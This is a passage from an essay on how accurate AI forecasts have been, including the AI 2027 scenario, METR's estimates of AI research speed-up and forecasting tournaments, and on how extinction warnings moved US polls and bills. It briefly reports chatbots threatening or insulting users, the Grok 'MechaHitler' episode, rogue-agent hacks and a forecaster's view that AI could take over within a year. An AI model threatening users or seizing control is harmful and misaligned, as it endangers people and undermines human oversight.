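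One result depends on which prediction is used. The testing organisation METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. Progress on that measure was 1.04 times as fast as a central path in the authors' forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as their published curve, which contained an error. The authors reported both figures, and a reader who relied on the published graph can reasonably use the lower one.

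They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. As they had predicted, AI agents were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and specialised coding agents were starting to change programmers' work. Some of the predictions were easy, and the authors admit that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it. They also predicted an end to the extreme incidents of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users unprompted. They can't decide whether "MechaHitler", an episode involving xAI's chatbot Grok, is a counterexample, because users had prompted some of the behaviour.

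The authors were grading their own work, which can lead to leniency, but they chose a lower figure than the 75 or 84 per cent that a different way of averaging would have given. They did this to stop the many predictions about computing power from dominating the result. By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had more data and raised their estimate to about 75 per cent.

Then the error changed direction, and progress began to run ahead of the scenario. In early November METR published the results of three months spent inside Anthropic, estimating that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from these figures that AI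 alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level it reached five months earlier than in the scenario.

Their forecasting model had given this a low probability. Even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. A 4 per cent forecast for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.92. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had reported little change in the authors' dates and said they felt "somewhat more confident".

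Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The group published the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes. The new dates also depend heavily on one estimate of the speed-up at one company, and that estimate has a wide range. If the true speed-up is nearer 1.3, the August model was not so badly wrong.

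*AI 2027* forecast progress that was too fast for 2025 and may have been too slow for 2026. Both gradings can be right because they measure different things. Benchmark scores and company valuations lagged behind the scenario, while AI's contribution to improving AI is apparently ahead of it. That contribution drives everything else in the scenario, so it matters more than the wrong forecast of a software score.

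### Tournaments, panels and surveys

Organised forecasting avoids some of these problems. Everyone gives a numerical answer to the same question by the same date, and the organisers publish the inaccurate forecasts along with the accurate ones.

The largest early effort to forecast AI risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier tournaments on politics and economics, and the rest were mostly specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate. They made forecasts, argued in teams and then revised their forecasts, but few changed their minds. At the end, the superforecasters' median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, and the AI specialists' was 3 per cent.

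Three years later the institute checked the questions that had come due, and both groups had been too slow about AI.

| Result reached by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
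| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better on every question listed, but their scores could still be poor. On the Olympiad question, their Brier score was 0.84 against 0.95 for the other group, where lower is better. People with excellent records of forecasting elections and wars did not transfer that skill to a rapidly improving technology. The more accurate participants did not agree about extinction, and the institute found no clear link between how well people did on the short-term questions and how worried they were about the long term.

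The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has regularly surveyed more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry staff since 2025. Its members generally expected slower progress than the heads of the frontier labs did. In the first results, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems since the list appeared in 2000.

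AI did it within a year, yet the forecast gets a good score of 0.16. This shows a weakness of scoring by a single deadline, since the experts get the same score whether the event comes in 2026 or 2039. Asking for several dates, as the panel often does, reveals that kind of error.

AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, runs a yearly forecasting survey that anyone can enter. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the 2025 round, describes it as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated AI research leads to a surge in abilities. Respondents overestimated progress on the SWE-bench Verified test, predicting a best score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 81. But they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

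### The mathematics results

Patel describes how quickly expectations about mathematics went out of date. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 it could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 AI was solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though people suspected that nobody had tried very hard to solve those. By the autumn OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

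In October OpenAI released hundreds more results, some on questions that leading mathematicians had worked on for decades. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture came in November.

Well-informed mathematicians had been more cautious. Epoch AI's interview with Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto covered whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem. A section of Patel's interview with Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, is headed "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer". That may still prove right, depending on what "dominate" means. Patel also quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields of study.

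Lab leaders Amodei and Clark were closer to the truth about AI's ability in mathematics than champions of forecasting tournaments were, although their talk of Nobel-level ability sounded like salesmanship in March 2025.

### Whether insiders do better than informed outsiders

Nobody has compared the accuracy of lab staff and well-read outsiders by asking both groups the same questions over several years. The expert panel comes closest. In the panel's early rounds, the institute found no systematic difference between the forecasts of industry staff and those of academics or policy researchers. That finding covers what the groups predicted rather than how accurate they were, and most of the questions have not come due.

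The named cases are mixed. Redwood Research, an outside group, made a more accurate forecast about Amodei's company in a post than Amodei did himself. But the same post gave its author's median date for fully automating research engineering at the leading lab as the start of 2032, which now looks too late to the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Insiders have tended to predict particular dates too early but to be right that the change would be large.

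Where people work also predicts their timelines less well than one might guess. On 27 November 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind. Erdil, the insider, had the longer timeline. He gave around a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and his median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo gave the same kind of explosion before 2029 a more than 50 per cent chance.

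Access to internal evidence seems to help most, whoever has it. METR's staff don't work for Anthropic, but their three months inside the company changed more forecasts than any employee's post did that autumn. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people reconsidering their timelines in response. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, is among those who now expect very fast progress, and he thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

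These changes of mind are not independent, though. Patel also cites the METR report, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on much of the essay.

### Checkable work and everything else

People at AI labs mostly write code, which models are easy to train on because it can be checked quickly and automatically. An engineer who has watched AI take over most of that work in eighteen months may expect the same to happen in law or medicine just as quickly.

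Even on code, daily experience can mislead. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without, assigned at random. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools, but afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. Those tools are now obsolete, and the slowdown probably doesn't hold for current ones. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about any figure that comes from asking staff how much AI helps them.

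In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see "a growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks. When the three researchers had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the results. They plan to repeat these first tests with better models, which may do better.

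They also claim that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. If they are right, an insider could correctly predict what every model can do and still be badly wrong about when new drugs reach patients. Amodei partly concedes this. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would face restrictions in the physical world.

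Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mathematics was an important reason. He accepts that AI is best at well-defined problems but argues that this is enough. Mathematicians value a new theory above a long list of settled conjectures, he says, but an AI lab wants whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, and doesn't much care why it works. Working through thousands of small ideas would therefore be worth far more in AI research than in mathematics.

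This answers half of the objection well. Much AI research does produce a number that can be checked, but some of those numbers take weeks and a great deal of computing power to obtain, unlike a proof checker's result. Erdil's doubts start with these constraints. He doesn't think there is enough evidence that better AI researchers, working with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, could keep accelerating for long. Patel's further step, from the best AI researcher to the best expert in every field, also requires the gains to carry over to work that nobody can grade automatically.

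A reader called Jim, who uses AI at work every day, told Patel that "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that he had spent a year and a half arguing that models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. Jim's experience is compatible with METR's findings, because METR measured well-scoped tasks at a company that builds the models and arranges its work around them, and few other workplaces are like that.

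Insiders are used to work that can be checked, which probably leads them to expect change too soon in fields such as medicine. The effect is probably weaker for their forecasts about AI research, which is more like coding. Erdil shows that not all insiders are affected.

Erdil and Kokotajlo, at least, made forecasts that can be scored. If Kokotajlo's "more than 50 per cent" means 55 per cent, and no such superintelligence exists by the end of 2028, he will score 0.30 and Erdil 0.04. If one does exist by then, Kokotajlo will score 0.20 and Erdil 0.64. Erdil also expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store, and that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

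## What the warnings did to public opinion and policy

Kokotajlo and Erdil won't know whose forecast was better until the end of 2028, but voters and legislators are already reacting to forecasts like theirs. Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI may threaten humanity, and some members of Congress want to slow its development or ban part of it. It is much harder to tell how much insiders' warnings contributed to this.

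### A year of polls

Many Americans thought AI might destroy humanity well before Jacob Coxon resigned. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent thought this somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

Several more polls followed in September 2026. Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico in the week after Coxon's post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17 per cent called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it. The highest figure came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 38 per cent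 were very concerned about a threat to human survival and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. In October, Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the research centre AP-NORC.

| Date | Pollster | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
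| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| 18 September 2026 (published) | CBS News | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
| 30 September 2026 (published) | Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
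| 8 October 2026 (published) | AP-NORC | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast |

The three figures about humanity's survival rise from 53 to 63 to 73 per cent within a year, but they don't show that fear grew, because the pollsters asked about different things. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent could truthfully tell YouGov that it is not very likely, Public First that the risk is moderate, and Quinnipiac that they are very concerned. SmarterArticles cites the Politico figures as evidence that "the belief rose on cue" in September, but the figures can't show that.

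Polls about the speed of AI can't be read as a single trend. In January 2026, 59 per cent of respondents told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, YouGov (2026) reported 71 per cent in a poll for the Economist. Read as one trend, the drop to AP-NORC's 64 per cent would suggest the opposite story, that people worried less after a summer of AI hacks and a month of extinction warnings.

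The format of a question can affect poll results as much as its subject. When The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, only about a quarter thought AI was likely to cause extinction, half the share in the Yahoo News poll. Some people will also call almost any catastrophe likely. In a 2023 YouGov poll about several ways humanity might end, 44 per cent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause it, and 25 per cent thought the same of an alien invasion.

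### Questions that pollsters repeated

Pollsters can measure change only by asking the same question again. The best series on extinction asks how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) asked a very large sample in April 2023, and a second YouGov (2023) poll repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives a result from late 2024, and YouGov (2026) asked again last spring.

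| Date | Adults | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | | | 36% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Public concern was almost the same in the last poll as in the first, although in that time Hinton left Google, the heads of three frontier labs signed a statement about extinction, OpenAI lost much of its safety staff, and *AI 2027* reached the vice president.

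In a longer Pew Research Center (2026) series on a broader question, the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent the following summer. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent in every survey since, the latest in June 2026. Nearly all of the rise came in about eight months, although SmarterArticles describes concern as "rising steadily". ChatGPT appeared at the start of those months and the first big wave of insiders' warnings came towards the end, so the series can't show how much of the rise was a reaction to the product and how much to the warnings.

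Only one of these repeated questions clearly spans September 2026. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the survey under a headline about souring views. When Quinnipiac asked again at the end of September, 53 per cent expected more harm, which it called little changed. But the question is not about extinction, and someone who has come to fear superintelligence in 2030 may still find a chatbot useful this week.

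A better comparison may soon be possible. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed about 1,300 people in February and March and about the same number in June and July, drawing from a panel recruited by random sampling and asking the same core questions about AI each time. A third round would show whether opinion changed after the summer.

### Why the polls can't identify a cause

Even a clear jump in September would be hard to attribute to Coxon or Hubinger, because so much else happened at the same time. The Korea Times reported that OpenAI had halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Public First began its interviews the day after Amodei published his essay on slowing down. Candidates were campaigning for the November midterm elections. Quinnipiac introduced its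 results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", a phrase that covers both the hacks and the people who talked about them.

The election can't explain all of the increase in worry, because worry seems to have grown in Britain too, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. But British readers saw the same hacks and posts as Americans did, so this doesn't help separate the effect of the hacks from that of the posts.

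A survey already under way on 8 September would give better evidence. Researchers could compare people who answered before Coxon posted with those who answered in the next two days. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of about four percentage points, so they could detect only a fairly large effect. They would also need to check whether the two groups were similar, since people who answer a survey at once often differ from those who need reminding. Other news could also explain a difference, since OpenAI announced a more powerful model on the day Coxon resigned and Anthropic published its reassessment of the Claude break-ins the day after.

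Researchers could solve this problem by randomly assigning people to four groups. One group would read Coxon's statement, another the same words attributed to a professor, a third a plain report of the Hugging Face attack, and the fourth nothing about AI. If the report raised concern as much as Coxon's statement did, the incidents could explain September's change in opinion without the insiders. If Coxon's statement raised concern more than the professor's, his job mattered. The researchers should question everyone again a month later, because a change in opinion that fades within minutes won't affect an election.

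### Experiments on the message

Critics of extinction warnings have argued for years that they draw attention away from real issues. When the Guardian asked for opinions on Hubinger's estimate, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called Terminator scenarios a large distraction, SmarterArticles reported. The most relevant published experiments had already tested this objection. They appear in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich.

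The researchers ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk to humanity, described its immediate effects on society, such as biased decisions, or stressed its benefits. They then measured how worried people were about each kind of danger.

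Catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which is evidence against the claim that extinction stories distract people from present harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction throughout.

Ordinary polls show the same order of priorities. In YouGov's survey last spring, 63 per cent were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 45 per cent about AI replacing jobs, against 18 per cent about the end of the human race. Even in a Quinnipiac University poll in late September, when the extinction debate was most prominent, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about autonomous agents.

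Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence against the claim that fear of extinction crowds out other worries in people's minds. Critics can still make the narrower claim that extinction warnings leave legislators and editors less time for other issues, since the experiments did not test this. The experiments also used headlines, which are much weaker than a week of television interviews, and none of the stories depended on the speaker having worked at a lab.

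The predicted date of human-level AI may matter less to the public than forecasters hope. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave Americans forecasts of its arrival ranging from 2026 to 2060. The earlier dates did little to change which policies people supported for dealing with job losses. This experiment gives little reason to think a shorter timeline sways voters, though Brundage may still be right that officials act only when a matter seems urgent.

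No comparable experiment appears to have varied the stated chance of extinction, such as 1, 10 or 50 per cent, or whether the speaker works for an AI company. The Politico poll gives a rough idea of how people see the speakers. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26 per cent called the warnings marketing. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent said they had little or no trust in those leaders. The two results are compatible, since people can believe that a leader's fear is sincere without trusting that leader.

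### Bills, officials and refusals

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most drastic bill of the year on 3 September and formally presented it on 23 September. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligence and suspend frontier development until a federal regulator exists, with penalties modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work. Coxon resigned five days after the announcement, so he can't have inspired the bill, although his post and the argument that followed probably brought it more attention. The July staff letter and the Hugging Face attack came early enough to have influenced it, but the timing alone doesn't prove that either did.

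Other politicians spoke up after the resignation. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, who wanted to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place" and called for mandatory safeguards and testing. His stated reason was the "grave harm" AI might do, a phrase that could refer to an insider's warning, a hacked company or a constituent's lost job.

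Members of Congress have also put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, which the AI policy newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsor or status | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
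| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is very close to what Amodei proposed in September, except that its evaluators would work for a government that could punish a company. The resemblance doesn't show where lawmakers got the idea. It could have come from Amodei, from bank supervision, where it is decades old, or from campaigners such as Brundage, who was arguing for outside audits months earlier.

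Insiders' words are easier to trace into the official record when someone puts them there deliberately, as William Saunders did with the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. In September 2026, the sponsors of state AI laws issued a joint statement that described the models' behaviour, rather than an employee's opinion, as a "warning shot". A legislator who cites an attack on a real company doesn't have to defend anyone's extinction estimate, so incidents may well help win more votes than insiders do, even when insiders explained why the incident mattered.

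President Trump dismissed the risk of extinction. On 11 September, before Amodei's essay came out, reporters in Dallas asked whether he had any concerns about it. "No, I don't have any," he replied, and added that he was worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI". He later called fears of extinction a hoax. Any bill Congress passes will need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to become law.

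Congress had public support for regulating AI, but few voters treated the issue as a priority. In the YouGov survey of last spring, 75 per cent already wanted more regulation, and in September 86 per cent told Quinnipiac that they favoured independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Yet in The Argument's poll only 6 per cent of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, so a senator has little reason to fear losing a seat over it.

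SmarterArticles makes a similar point by citing a February 2026 protest in London, which drew about 300 people and was the largest ever held about AI safety. It also cites the fact that people keep using chatbots after saying AI may kill them, which is less persuasive because refusing to use a chatbot would do almost nothing to prevent extinction. Frequent users are also more worried. In 2023, YouGov found that 63 per cent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37 per cent of those who never used them.

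### Could the warnings do harm?

#### Fatigue

The YouGov series gives mixed evidence on whether people stop listening when they hear warnings of extinction every few months. Concern about extinction fell from 46 per cent to 36 per cent in the twenty months after April 2023, while warnings continued. But it was back at 45 per cent by April 2026, which would be odd if people had stopped listening. The earlier fall may only mean that AI was in the news less.

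Coxon's post is further evidence against fatigue. Coxon was repeating what others had said, as Lichtenberg noted, but he reached a far larger audience than any of them. Fatigue might still come later if people remember dates. Many readers now associate *AI 2027* and Coxon's "end of next year" with 2027, and an uneventful 2028 would test their patience more than another open letter would.

#### Partisan sorting

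In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Much of the 19-point rise in worry among liberals probably came after April 2026. If liberals make up about 30 per cent of adults, the rise would add nearly six points to the national figure, but that figure was no higher in April 2026 than in 2023. The rise could have come earlier if moderates became less worried over the same period.

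Other polls also show a partisan gap, though its size depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 per cent of Trump voters. A few days later, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

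The partisan divide may come from party leaders rather than insiders. The leaders took opposite sides during the same months, and voters often follow their leaders on subjects they haven't thought about much. Some division also existed before the summer. In March, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that a technology of some kind would end the human race. The divide could still harm the insiders' cause, because a law that only one party wants may not survive the next change of government. For now, the parties' voters differ less than their politicians do. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Trump voters were almost evenly divided on whether to pause AI, with 44 per cent in favour and 40 per cent for carrying on.

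#### Speeding up the race

Anyone who hears a warning that superintelligence is three years away also hears that someone will soon have it. A government may conclude that its rival must not get it first, and an investor that now is the time to buy. Aschenbrenner drew both conclusions in public. In Dallas, Trump answered a question about extinction by talking about winning.

Some testimony suggests that warnings about AI have sped up its development in the past. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had warned about superintelligence for many years. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling a critic, but he was in a position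 to know why OpenAI began. Anthropic's founders also feared the technology they went on to build.

No one knows whether the warnings of 2026 had the same effect. Companies were already spending enormous sums on computing power, and better models, growing revenue or fear of China could explain higher spending after September as easily as anything Coxon wrote. To find a race effect, researchers would need records of how boards and officials made particular decisions, and companies and governments seldom release such records until years later.

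The public, at least, leaned toward slowing AI development. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent thought AI was "good enough" and wanted a pause, while 31 per cent wanted companies to keep building more advanced systems. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.
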